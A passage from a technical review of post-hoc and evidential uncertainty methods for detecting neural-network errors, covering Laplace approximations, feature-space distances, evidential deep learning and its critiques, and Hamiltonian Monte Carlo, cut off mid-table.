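With two classes, averaging the predicted probability over a Gaussian centered on the original logit doesn't change the predicted label, because a positive logit always gives an average above 0.5. Averaging can change the label when there are three classes. Suppose the original logits are (0.5, 0, 0), and the second logit is equally likely to be 3 higher or 3 lower. The average probabilities are then about 0.34, 0.45 and 0.21, so the predicted label changes from the first class to the second.

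| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Second logit at 3 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Second logit at −3 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

The predicted label changes from class 1 to class 2 even though the mean logits stay the same. The highest probability is 0.45 before and after, so someone who looks only at MSP would miss the change. Such changes are rare in practice, but they do happen. In the medical comparison by Bernhardt and colleagues, the last-layer Laplace approximation slightly lowered accuracy on colon tissue.

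To keep a validated classifier's output, the system should report the frozen network's label and compute the new score for that label. In the example, it would report class 1 with an averaged probability of 0.34, not 0.45, which is the averaged probability of a different class. If the averaged label differs from the original, that can serve as a further warning. Any test of the score should then use the original network's errors, since the monitor has to catch those.

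When a network outputs quantities, such as the corners of a bounding box, its linear approximation has no softmax to distort it, so the mean equals the original output. Sampling and averaging would give a slightly different box, and Zhang and colleagues object that the spread then applies to a box the detector never produced.

### How well Laplace scores rank errors

*Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) tests two close relatives of the Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10. Both estimate how much a prediction would vary with different training data. The first assumes that labels are equally noisy everywhere. The second estimates how far the prediction would move if each training example were left out in turn, which makes it sensitive to regions where the labels are unreliable. The failure AUROCs below are averaged over five runs.

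| Score | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Equal noise, all layers | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Leave-one-out, all layers | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Equal noise, last layer | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Leave-one-out, last layer | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Using all layers helps, especially for the equal-noise score, and takes minutes, whereas training an ensemble of transformers takes hours. But the comparison leaves out MSP, which reached 0.92 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10 in the studies by Hendrycks and Gimpel and by Kalita and Singh. Those studies used different networks, which made different errors, so the gap is only suggestive. A plausible reason for it is that the scores in this comparison measure only variance and ignore how close the logits are to a tie.

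Laplace also failed to beat MSP consistently in the direct comparisons on medical images and with CLIP.

For large pretrained models, researchers usually restrict the Gaussian to the small set of weights that fine-tuning adds. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) restricts it further, to a small square matrix in each layer. For a 16-by-16 matrix, a diagonal Gaussian stores 256 variances per layer. The estimate excludes all uncertainty about the pretrained weights.

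The choice of layers matters here too. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* collects results for a language model on school science questions, where calibration error was 11.6 percent with Laplace on the last layer and 5.4 percent with Laplace on all the fine-tuned layers. Laplace can also be slow. On BERT, a smaller language model, a Laplace prediction took 313 milliseconds, compared with 3.1 milliseconds for an ordinary pass.

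### Distances in feature space

Other methods leave the weights alone and ask whether an input resembles the training data. The Mahalanobis score records the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and the covariance $\Sigma$ of features around those means. A new input with features $\phi$ gets the score

$$d^2 = \min_c\,(\phi - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi - \mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance measures each deviation against the normal spread. A deviation of 5 counts as 0.25 if the feature's standard deviation is 10, and as 25 if it is 1.

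The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an input is, which can be a poor guide to the chance of error. Suppose two equally common classes have a single Gaussian feature with means 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1. An input at 2 has a squared distance of 4 from both means, so either label is wrong half the time. An input at −3 has a squared distance of 9 from the first mean and 49 from the second, and the chance that it belongs to the second class is about 2 in a billion. Yet the input at −3 ranks as more uncertain by Mahalanobis score, the reverse of the ranking Chow's rule requires. This fits the FD-Shifts results, where the Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on unseen classes but not on familiar images.

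Recent work still concentrates on unfamiliar inputs. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) combined features from a middle and a late layer to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from three unfamiliar sets, with an average AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.883 for an ensemble of five networks. The comparison favors the method because Ray trained its final stage on 5,000 house-number images from the same collection as one of those three sets. Adding a training penalty that pulls each class's features into a tighter cluster improved classification but lowered the AUROC to 0.937.

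Tight clusters are a mild form of feature collapse, in which the network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones. No distance score can recover a difference that the features have lost. Two methods try to prevent this during training with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. Many image networks consist of blocks that compute $x + g(x)$. If $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $L < 1$, then

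$$\|(x + g(x)) - (x' + g(x'))\| \ge (1 - L)\,\|x - x'\|,$$

so with $L = 0.5$ a block can at worst halve the distance between two inputs.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) trains a network in this way, then fits a separate Gaussian to each class's features and treats low density as epistemic uncertainty. It measures ambiguity with softmax entropy. The spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP) also replaces the last layer with what Mucsányi and colleagues describe as an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the data.

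Neither DDU nor SNGP meets the constraint if the network was trained without spectral normalisation. One can still fit DDU's Gaussians to the frozen features, but without the protection that spectral normalisation gives against feature collapse. SNGP also does not transfer easily to transformers, according to *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*.

GAPA, a method by Bergna and colleagues, adds uncertainty to the units in a chosen layer of a frozen network. Each unit normally applies a fixed function to its input. GAPA replaces that function with a Gaussian process whose mean is the original function, so the point prediction stays the same. The variance is small near values that occurred on the training data and grows with distance from them. To save time, the method condenses those values into cluster centres and uses only the 50 nearest. It then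 carries the variance through the remaining layers with simple rules. For example, a linear layer with weights $W$ turns input variances $v_j$ into output variances $\sum_j W_{ij}^2 v_j$, ignoring correlations between units. GAPA matched or beat other post-hoc methods on calibration and on detecting unfamiliar inputs, but these results don't establish how well it ranks ordinary errors.

### Checkpoints and singular values

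Stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian (SWAG) estimates the spread of plausible weights from how the weights vary late in training. It saves the weights at intervals, computes their mean and covariance, and samples new networks from the resulting Gaussian. If only the final weights are available, SWAG requires further training.

SWAG centres its distribution over weights on the mean of the checkpoints rather than on the validated network, so even its central prediction can differ from that network's. In the medical comparison, SWAG classified breast ultrasound images more accurately than the single network but was not consistently better at ranking errors. The higher accuracy helps someone still choosing a classifier, but SWAG produces a new model that needs its own validation.

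Singular value ensembles are cheap in parameters but also require training. Any weight matrix factors into

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top,$$

where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are directions and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each direction. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* freezes the directions from a pretrained model and gives each ensemble member its own strengths, biases and final layer. A matrix of 768 by 768 has 589,824 entries but only 768 strengths. Eight members add about 1 percent to the size of BERT, though each still needs its own pass at prediction time. The members start with strengths about 1 percent apart and drift further apart as they train.

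On CIFAR-100, a singular value ensemble with four members had an AURC of 0.028 with MSP as the score, the same as a deep ensemble of four. Mutual information did worse, with an AURC of 0.035 for the singular value ensemble and 0.034 for the deep ensemble. These two results were almost the same even though mutual information on familiar images averaged 0.007 for the singular value ensemble and 0.110 for the deep ensemble.

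The method depends on good pretraining. With random starting weights it was the worst of the ensembles, because it could only rescale meaningless directions. If the pretrained directions contain a misleading shortcut, every member can inherit it. The method is an attractive alternative to a deep ensemble for a model that needs fine-tuning anyway, but it doesn't help when the network has to stay fixed.

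### Object detectors

The straight-line Laplace approximation is slow for object detectors because they produce many outputs at once. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CenterPoint, which finds objects in laser scans of streets and describes each with a box of nine numbers. With 97 boxes in an average scene, the approximation needs nearly 900 backward passes through the network and takes 10.6 seconds. Their faster method changes the weights very slightly in ten random directions, drawn from the Laplace Gaussian, and measures how the boxes move. This takes 0.54 seconds for all boxes together and keeps the original boxes as the output.

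When every box with above-average uncertainty was flagged, the shortcut caught 40 percent of the inaccurate boxes, against 14 percent for the full calculation and 9 percent for dropout. A detector can catch more errors simply by flagging more boxes, so the comparison also needs the share of accurate boxes that each method flagged. That share can be calculated approximately from the other reported rates.

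| Method | Inaccurate boxes flagged (%) | Accurate boxes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 9 | 6 |
| Laplace, full calculation, output layers | 14 | 33 |
| Laplace, shortcut, output layers | 40 | 36 |
| Laplace, shortcut, all layers | 33 | 25 |

Applied only to the output layers, the shortcut was barely better than flagging boxes at random, and the full calculation was worse than random. Including all layers separated the two groups better, in line with what Nodet and George found for classifiers. That advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues estimated the curvature from a tenth of the training data, and the method flagged about 37 percent of each group.

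The gap between the shortcut and the calculation it approximates is also odd. Rounding errors may explain some of it, because the weight changes were scaled by one ten-millionth, close to the resolution of 32-bit arithmetic. These figures describe only one threshold per method, so a failure AUROC would be a fairer test.

### Robot policies

A vision-language-action policy turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, added a distance score to one such policy, SmolVLA, without altering its actions. The score compares the policy's internal features $z$ with the features $Z$ of its training demonstrations:

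$$u(z) = k(z,z) - k(z,Z)\,(K + \lambda I)^{-1} k(Z,z).$$

Here $k$ measures similarity and falls from 1 towards 0 with distance, $K$ holds the similarities among the demonstrations, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With a single demonstration, $u$ is almost 0 at the demonstration itself, 0.63 one kernel width away and 0.98 two kernel widths away. We can calculate $u$ without a record of which actions succeeded.

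On ten simulated household tasks, the distance score predicted which tasks the policy would fail about as well as disagreement between two separately trained policies did, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.75. Scoring 500 starting situations on a graphics processor took 0.8 minutes with the distance score and 38.8 minutes with disagreement. But counting the demonstrations for each task did at least as well as either, with a correlation of 0.82. The policy had initially seen demonstrations of only three of the ten tasks and failed almost every attempt at the other seven, so any score that separated those three from the rest would correlate well with failure.

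Ranking situations within one task is harder, and the count is useless for it. On this test, the failure AUROC was 0.61 for a score on the features closest to the robot's actions, 0.57 for a score on the combined image and text features, and 0.55 for the disagreement between the two policies. Chance limits how well any score can do here, since about 44 percent of the variation in success was between repeated attempts from the same starting situation.

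Scoring takes little computation, so each input can have its own score. When Keller and colleagues strongly paraphrased the instruction, a score on the instruction alone perfectly separated the altered cases from the originals, while scores on the raw camera images did no better than chance. An operator could then see that the wording was unfamiliar but the scene was not. The operator could not tell from this whether the robot would fail, because a paraphrase does not change the correct movements.

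## Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning trains one network to output a second-order distribution. A single pass then gives both a prediction and a score for how much evidence supports it, without an ensemble or repeated dropout passes. But ordinary training labels don't determine how wide the distribution should be, so the size of the score depends largely on the training setup. The score can still help rank errors, though so far it has worked mostly for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

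### From evidence to uncertainty

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace the softmax with a function that never outputs a negative number, such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The outputs $e_1, \dots, e_K$ are the evidence for each of the $K$ classes. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, from which the predicted probabilities $p_k$ and the uncertainty $u$ follow:

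$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

With no evidence, every parameter is 1 and the distribution is flat, so all probability vectors are equally plausible. The uncertainty is then 1 and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates. The table shows the calculation for three classes.

| Evidence | Parameters | Sum | Uncertainty | Predicted probabilities |
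|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 4 | 0.75 | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (27, 0, 0) | (28, 1, 1) | 30 | 0.1 | (0.93, 0.03, 0.03) |
| (9, 9, 9) | (10, 10, 10) | 30 | 0.1 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |

The last two rows have the same uncertainty, but if the probabilities are accurate, a prediction in the bottom row would be wrong two times out of three. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes vacuity, a lack of evidence, from dissonance, conflict within the evidence. The score $u$ measures only vacuity, which researchers often equate with epistemic uncertainty. A failure detector that uses $u$ alone would therefore accept an ambiguous input as readily as a clear one.

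### The training loss

Sensoy and colleagues train the network on the squared error between the label and the class probabilities, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. If $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the loss for one example is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k - p_k)^2 + \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{S+1}\right] + \lambda_t\, \text{KL}\big(\text{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big).$$

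The sum contains the squared error of the mean prediction and the variance of the distribution. The last term, the regulariser, measures how far the distribution $\text{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)$ is from flat. Resetting the true class's parameter to 1 gives $\tilde\alpha$, so the penalty applies only to evidence for wrong classes. Its weight $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, which gives the network time to learn before the penalty pushes it towards zero evidence.

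Here is the loss for two of the outputs above, with the penalty at full weight.

| Evidence | True class | Squared error | Variance | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | any | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.83 |
| (27, 0, 0) | first | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.01 |
| (27, 0, 0) | second | 1.81 | 0.004 | 4.11 | 5.92 |

The loss penalizes strong evidence for the wrong class far more than no evidence, so the network minimizes the loss by assigning no evidence to training examples that it can't classify.

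Sensoy and colleagues illustrate the result by rotating a handwritten 1 in steps. Between 60 and 100 degrees, an ordinary softmax network labelled it a 2 with high confidence, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. They also trained networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The evidential network's accuracy on those classes was 83 percent, compared with 76 for the softmax network, 79 for a deep ensemble and 84 for dropout. Its predictions had the highest entropy on images from the other five classes.

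On familiar classes, the accuracy of accepted predictions rose as the uncertainty threshold became stricter. Sensoy and colleagues plotted this only for their own method, so the result does not show that their method finds errors better than MSP.

### Variants for classification and regression

This loss does not control the evidence for inputs unlike the training data. Prior networks address this by adding unfamiliar inputs to the training set and teaching the network to output a flat distribution for them. Posterior networks, which Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead tie the evidence to how densely the training examples cover each part of feature space. For a class with $N_k$ training examples, an input with features $f(x)$ gets the evidence

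$$e_k = N_k \, q_k(f(x)),$$

where $q_k$ is a learned probability density for that class. The density should approach zero far from the training examples, taking the evidence with it. The loss is the average log loss over the Dirichlet distribution, minus $\lambda$ times the distribution's entropy, so it rewards wide distributions.

*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) found no clear benefit from either addition on real images. Prior networks were sensitive to the choice of architecture, and the density models could perform poorly even with a moderate number of features.

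Deep evidential regression, which Amini and colleagues proposed in 2020, predicts quantities rather than classes. The network has four outputs. One is the predicted value $\gamma$, and the other three, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, describe the uncertainty. Together they define a t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, whose squared width is $\beta(1+\nu)/(\alpha\nu)$. The method splits the uncertainty into

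$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{(\alpha-1)\,\nu}.$$

The loss is the negative log-likelihood under the t-distribution plus the penalty $\lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$. The factor $2\nu+\alpha$ represents the total evidence, so the penalty for a given amount of evidence grows with the prediction error $|y-\gamma|$.

### Why labels do not determine the spread

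Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) begin their critique in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* by arguing that the training data contain no sample of the second-order distribution the network is meant to learn. The usual way to learn a distribution is from a sample of it, which here would be several different probability vectors for one input. But the true class probabilities for an input are fixed, so such a sample can't exist even in principle. The training set contains only single outcomes. The label "malignant" is evidence about the probability of malignancy, but not about how unsure the network should be of that probability.

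Without a regulariser, the usual loss for classification rewards false certainty. It averages the squared error or log loss over the second-order distribution, and this average is never lower than the loss of the mean prediction. The network can therefore reduce its loss by narrowing the distribution around the mean. If a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses, the loss is lowest when the distribution puts all its probability on 0.7, just as it is for 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses.

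Other versions average the predictions before computing the loss. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, prove that the labels then do not constrain the spread of the Dirichlet distribution at all. For example, parameters of (7, 3) and (700, 300) give the same mean and therefore the same loss, although the second pair has a hundred times the total evidence.

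The regulariser therefore has to set the spread. Shen and colleagues work out the answer it gives for a family of methods that includes posterior networks and the more successful kind of prior network. If $\eta_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ for an input, the parameters that minimise the expected loss are

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{\eta_k}{\lambda}.$$

This formula contains the penalty weight $\lambda$ but not the number of training examples. The table compares the formula with Bayesian inference for a coin that lands heads in 70 percent of tosses. With a flat prior, the two Bayesian parameters are the number of heads plus 1 and the number of tails plus 1. Each entry is $u$, which is 2 divided by the sum of the parameters.

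| Tosses | Bayesian | Evidential, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Evidential, $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.167 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 0.00002 | 0.167 | 0.020 |

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the evidential parameters after ten tosses are (8, 4), which is the correct Bayesian answer, but they are still (8, 4) after 100,000 tosses. Bayesian inference applies the prior once, so more data outweigh it, whereas evidential training applies the penalty to every example, so the penalty grows with the data. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 divided by the number of tosses would restore the Bayesian answer for the coin, but for photographs nobody knows how many training images count as repeats of a given input. Bengs and colleagues also object that the user would still control the uncertainty from outside.

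The formula does not hold exactly for the original loss of Sensoy and colleagues, which uses squared error and penalises only evidence for wrong classes. The best output under that loss still depends on the label probabilities and the penalty weight, not on the amount of data. If an input's label is certain, the loss places no limit on the evidence for the true class.

### Tests of the critique

Shen and colleagues trained several evidential methods on increasingly large samples of real data. Test accuracy rose, but mutual information on the test set stayed almost constant. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which should depend only on the data, varied with $\lambda$.

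Jürgens and colleagues tested whether an evidential network's spread matches how much predictions vary between training sets. They generated artificial data with two classes and one input variable, drew 100 training sets, trained an ordinary network on each, and used the spread of the 100 predictions as the reference. Without a regulariser, an evidential network trained on the averaged loss gave intervals that were far too narrow. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the intervals widened but still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Other values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.5 did little to change this.

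Jürgens and colleagues also trained 40 networks on one dataset, changing only the starting weights. The amount of evidence varied widely between runs when the networks averaged predictions before computing the loss, as expected from the theory. When they averaged the loss instead, evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. A regulariser reduced both problems. Jürgens and colleagues describe it as setting an uncertainty budget, because its strength, $\lambda$, fixes the total uncertainty that the network spreads over the training examples.

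The reference distribution is a choice, and Jürgens and colleagues do not present it as the true epistemic uncertainty. It captures variation between training sets but not errors that all the networks share. Still, a method that cannot match this simpler target is unlikely to measure epistemic uncertainty on any absolute scale.

A simulation by Bengs and colleagues is weaker evidence than it first appears. They measured the entropy of the best second-order distribution for a coin, on a scale from 0 for a single point to 9.97 for a flat distribution. For a fair coin and $\lambda = 0.1$, the entropy fell from 7.38 after 10 tosses to 1.58 after 100,000, so the uncertainty shrank with more data. The results depend almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by $\lambda$; 100 tosses with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 10,000 tosses with $\lambda = 10$ both give 6.53. One would expect this pattern if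 the penalty were counted once for the whole dataset instead of once per toss. The simulation supports the narrower claim that $\lambda$ controls the size of the uncertainty, since the entropy after 100,000 tosses was 0 with no penalty and 4.87 with $\lambda = 10$.

### The same problem in regression

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) shows that different combinations of the regression method's four outputs can give the same predicted distribution. The table gives three settings with $\alpha = 2$ and the same predicted value.

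| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Squared width | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 9 | 1.64 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 16.4 | 9 | 16.4 | 1.64 |

All three settings fit any set of observations equally well, but most of the uncertainty is epistemic in the top row and due to noise in the bottom row. The penalty therefore determines which setting is preferred, and it favours a small $\nu$ whatever the data. Training until the loss stopped falling would make nearly all the estimated uncertainty epistemic.

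Real training stops earlier, and the method often gives sensible results. To find out why, Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on 1,000 points from the curve $y = x^3$, with added noise of standard deviation 3. The epistemic estimate was correctly high outside the range of the training data, but the aleatoric estimate, which should have been 3 everywhere, peaked at about 0.7. Large errors early in training make $\nu$ fall quickly, and the fall slows as the predictions improve. The epistemic score therefore largely reflects how fast the network learned each part of the curve.

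Meinert and colleagues also repeated a test in which a network estimates the distance to every pixel in photographs of rooms. The epistemic score was nearly the same as the width of the t-distribution, which people would normally interpret as noise. A standard network that predicts only a mean and a variance could also separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Longer training improved this separation but worsened calibration.

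### Replies to the critique

Shen and colleagues point out that two of the three main proofs by Bengs and colleagues wrongly set the entropy of a single-point distribution to 0. For continuous distributions, entropy falls without limit as the distribution narrows, so the correct value is minus infinity. Any positive penalty weight then makes the loss infinite at complete certainty, which refutes the claim that a small weight leads to false certainty.

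The correction strengthens the rest of the critique. Bengs and colleagues had argued that too large a weight stops the uncertainty from vanishing as data accumulate. Every positive weight does so, according to the formula of Shen and colleagues. In a 2023 follow-up paper, Bengs and colleagues argued that no loss can reward honest second-order predictions. Shen and colleagues show that this argument applies only to losses that compare the prediction with labels, not to training a network to copy an existing second-order distribution.

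Another reply is that the critique is correct but does not matter for many uses. Jürgens and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only scores that can be compared between inputs, and Meinert and colleagues make a similar point about rejecting predictions. If a high score only sends a case to a human, its absolute value hardly matters, and a heuristic that takes little compute can be very useful. This is a good defence of evidential scores as detectors, but it means giving up the claim that they measure epistemic uncertainty. It also does not show that the scores rank inputs correctly.

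### Revised methods

The most direct fix is to give the network a second-order distribution to learn from. Shen and colleagues train several ordinary networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Its epistemic uncertainty does fall as the training set grows. Prediction still takes one pass, but training takes at least as much computation as training an ensemble, and the evidential network can reproduce any confident mistake that all the ordinary networks share.

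Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, change the shape of the distribution. A single Dirichlet with parameters above 1 has one peak, so it can't express the belief that an image is clearly either a 4 or a 9. Their network outputs a weighted mixture of Dirichlet distributions,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \text{Dir}(\alpha + \tau\, \mathbf{1}_k),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_k$ is 1 for class $k$ and 0 elsewhere. The network chooses the weights $\pi_k$ and the amount $\tau$ of extra evidence for each input. When they trained on clean and ambiguous handwritten digits, the standard method's epistemic scores for ambiguous digits overlapped heavily with those for pictures of clothing. The new method separated the two groups. Yoon and Kim also report the best results to date on detecting misclassified inputs, and an epistemic score that falls with more data.

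Those results support using the method as a detector, but they do not resolve the objection about labels, because the loss still compares the distribution with single outcomes. The method limits the evidence through spectral normalisation instead of an explicit penalty, so the scale of the uncertainty still depends on a design choice.

Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, address a different defect, which lowers accuracy. When ReLU sets the evidence for every class to zero, the gradient is also zero, so the network learns nothing from that training example, even if its label is clear. On CIFAR-100, a standard evidential network with ReLU reached about 36 percent accuracy, far below an ordinary softmax network. Smoother functions reduce the problem but don't remove it, and the exponential function gives the strongest learning signal near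 zero evidence. Pandey and colleagues add a term to the loss that rewards evidence for the correct class, so that the network keeps learning from such examples. This helps failure detection by reducing the number of errors, but it doesn't resolve the uncertainty about what the spread means.

*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty from a finished model, without evidential training. It treats each feature entering the last layer as evidence for or against each possible output. Dempster–Shafer theory, a set of rules for combining evidence, turns these features into a conflict score and an ignorance score in a single pass. On four models that answer questions about images, the two scores improved AUROC over strong baselines by a relative 10.4 and 7.5 percent. Conflict was high for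 hallucinations, where the answer does not match the image, and ignorance for unfamiliar inputs. The method outputs no Dirichlet distribution, so the critique of evidential training does not apply to it. The tests also covered deliberate attacks and harmful responses, so they are hard to compare with tests on a classifier's errors.

### Ranking errors with an evidential score

A score with no valid epistemic meaning can still rank predictions correctly by how likely they are to be wrong. The formula from Shen and colleagues shows which scores could do this for the methods they analyse. For example, if there are two classes, $\lambda = 0.01$ and the network reaches the optimum, a clear lesion with true probabilities (0.99, 0.01) gets the parameters (100, 2), and an ambiguous lesion with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) gets (51, 51).

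| Lesion | Parameters | Uncertainty $u$ | Highest predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | (100, 2) | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Ambiguous | (51, 51) | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The total evidence is the same for every familiar input, so $u$ can't distinguish these two. The highest predicted probability ranks them correctly, as Chow's rule requires, but an ideal softmax network would rank them the same way. So in principle, the second-order distribution has no advantage on familiar inputs. Real networks don't reach the optimum everywhere, and $u$ may detect some errors where they don't.

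Shen and colleagues show that evidential training closely resembles a method that raises the energy score on familiar inputs and lowers it on unfamiliar ones. If the parameters are exponentials of the logits, $\log S$ is exactly the energy score, so $u$ ranks inputs in the same order. In Kalita and Singh's tests, the energy score was much worse than MSP at ranking ordinary errors, so $u$ should be better at finding unfamiliar inputs than at finding mistakes on familiar ones.

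An evidential network's score can detect unfamiliar inputs well without measuring epistemic uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that epistemic uncertainty concerns which label is right, not whether an input resembles the training data. With enough data, a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty could become low even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Shen and colleagues found that detection on CIFAR-10 kept improving as they reduced $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.0001. The best detector was thus the network with the most extreme evidence for familiar images, and how extreme that evidence is is unrelated to how much the network has learned.

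Direct evidence on how well evidential methods detect errors is mixed. Shen and colleagues compared how well these methods found misclassified images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using total uncertainty as the score. The standard methods performed about equally well, while networks trained to reproduce the spread of several other networks' predictions did better, especially on CIFAR-100. The comparison did not include an ordinary softmax network. On CIFAR-10, the evidential method MoDEX nearly matched a deep ensemble in both accuracy and error detection, so an evidential method can detect errors well on data similar to its training data.

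ImageNet is a harder test. In the *probly* benchmark, which averaged three ResNet-50 runs, the method of Sensoy and colleagues and posterior networks both did worse than a single ordinary network at selective prediction. They were also among the worst at detecting clearly unfamiliar images, where their epistemic scores should have helped most. The benchmark measured selective prediction by accuracy averaged over rejection rates, which depends on how many mistakes the classifier makes as well as how well the scores rank them. Mucsányi and colleagues found in their benchmark that evidential methods can rank errors well on ImageNet while classifying less accurately, so a user who switches to one may have more errors to catch.

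## More exact Bayesian inference

Deep ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation all approximate a posterior that nobody can compute exactly, and their epistemic scores mostly rank errors no better than MSP does. A defender of Bayesian methods can argue that the approximations are to blame, in which case samples that follow the posterior more closely should detect errors better. Researchers have drawn such samples for small networks, using enormous amounts of compute. The samples classified familiar images better than a deep ensemble and corrupted images worse, but there is little direct evidence on how well they rank errors.

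### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats a network's weights $w$ as the position of a particle on a landscape. The height at each point is the negative logarithm of the posterior density, apart from a constant:

$$U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w).$$

Low ground therefore consists of weight settings that fit the data and suit the prior. The algorithm repeats four steps:

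1. Push the particle in a random direction by drawing a momentum $m$ from a Gaussian, with one entry per weight.
2. Simulate its path in many small steps of size $\Delta$. Each step updates the momentum by $-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w)$, moves the weights by $\Delta m$, and updates the momentum again at the new position.
3. Compare the total energy $E = U(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|m\|^2$ at the two ends of the path. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{E_{\text{start}} - E_{\text{end}}})$, and otherwise keep the old ones.
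4. Record the current weights as one sample.

An exact simulation would conserve energy, so every path would be accepted. Finite steps introduce small errors, and if these raise the energy by 0.5, the path is accepted with probability 0.61. Accepting or rejecting paths this way removes the bias from the finite steps, so the samples follow the exact posterior in the long run. HMC requires no assumption about the posterior's shape, whereas a Laplace approximation fits a single Gaussian to it.

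The second step takes the most computation because each small move requires a gradient over the whole training set. Some samplers reduce this computation by using a small batch of examples for each gradient, as ordinary training does. The batches add noise, and these samplers usually skip the acceptance test, so their samples can be biased.

### A reference posterior for image classifiers

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on networks with practical architectures, using 512 Google TPU chips. For each task, they ran three chains from different starting weights and discarded the first 50 samples of each.

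| Task | Network | Samples kept | Gradients per sample | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20-layer ResNet | 720 | 70,248 | about 1 hour |
| CIFAR-100 | 20-layer ResNet | 120 | 70,248 | about 1 hour |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Convolutional and recurrent | 1,200 | 24,836 | 105 seconds |

The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training set. Training the deep ensemble of 50 networks used for comparison took 25,000 passes.

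No finite run can prove that a chain has found every important region of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues found that predictions varied little more across pooled chains than within a single chain for 91 percent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 percent on the film reviews. Some weights differed clearly between chains, so the samples are better evidence about the posterior's predictions than about its weights.

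The table compares HMC with methods that need less compute on CIFAR-10. Agreement is the percentage of images on which a method predicts the same label as HMC. For HMC itself, agreement is between one chain and the other two. SGLD samples by taking noisy training steps on small batches, and the cyclical sampler repeatedly raises and lowers its step size. The variational method fits a Gaussian to the posterior.

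| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, clean | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 | 94.0 | 86.0 |
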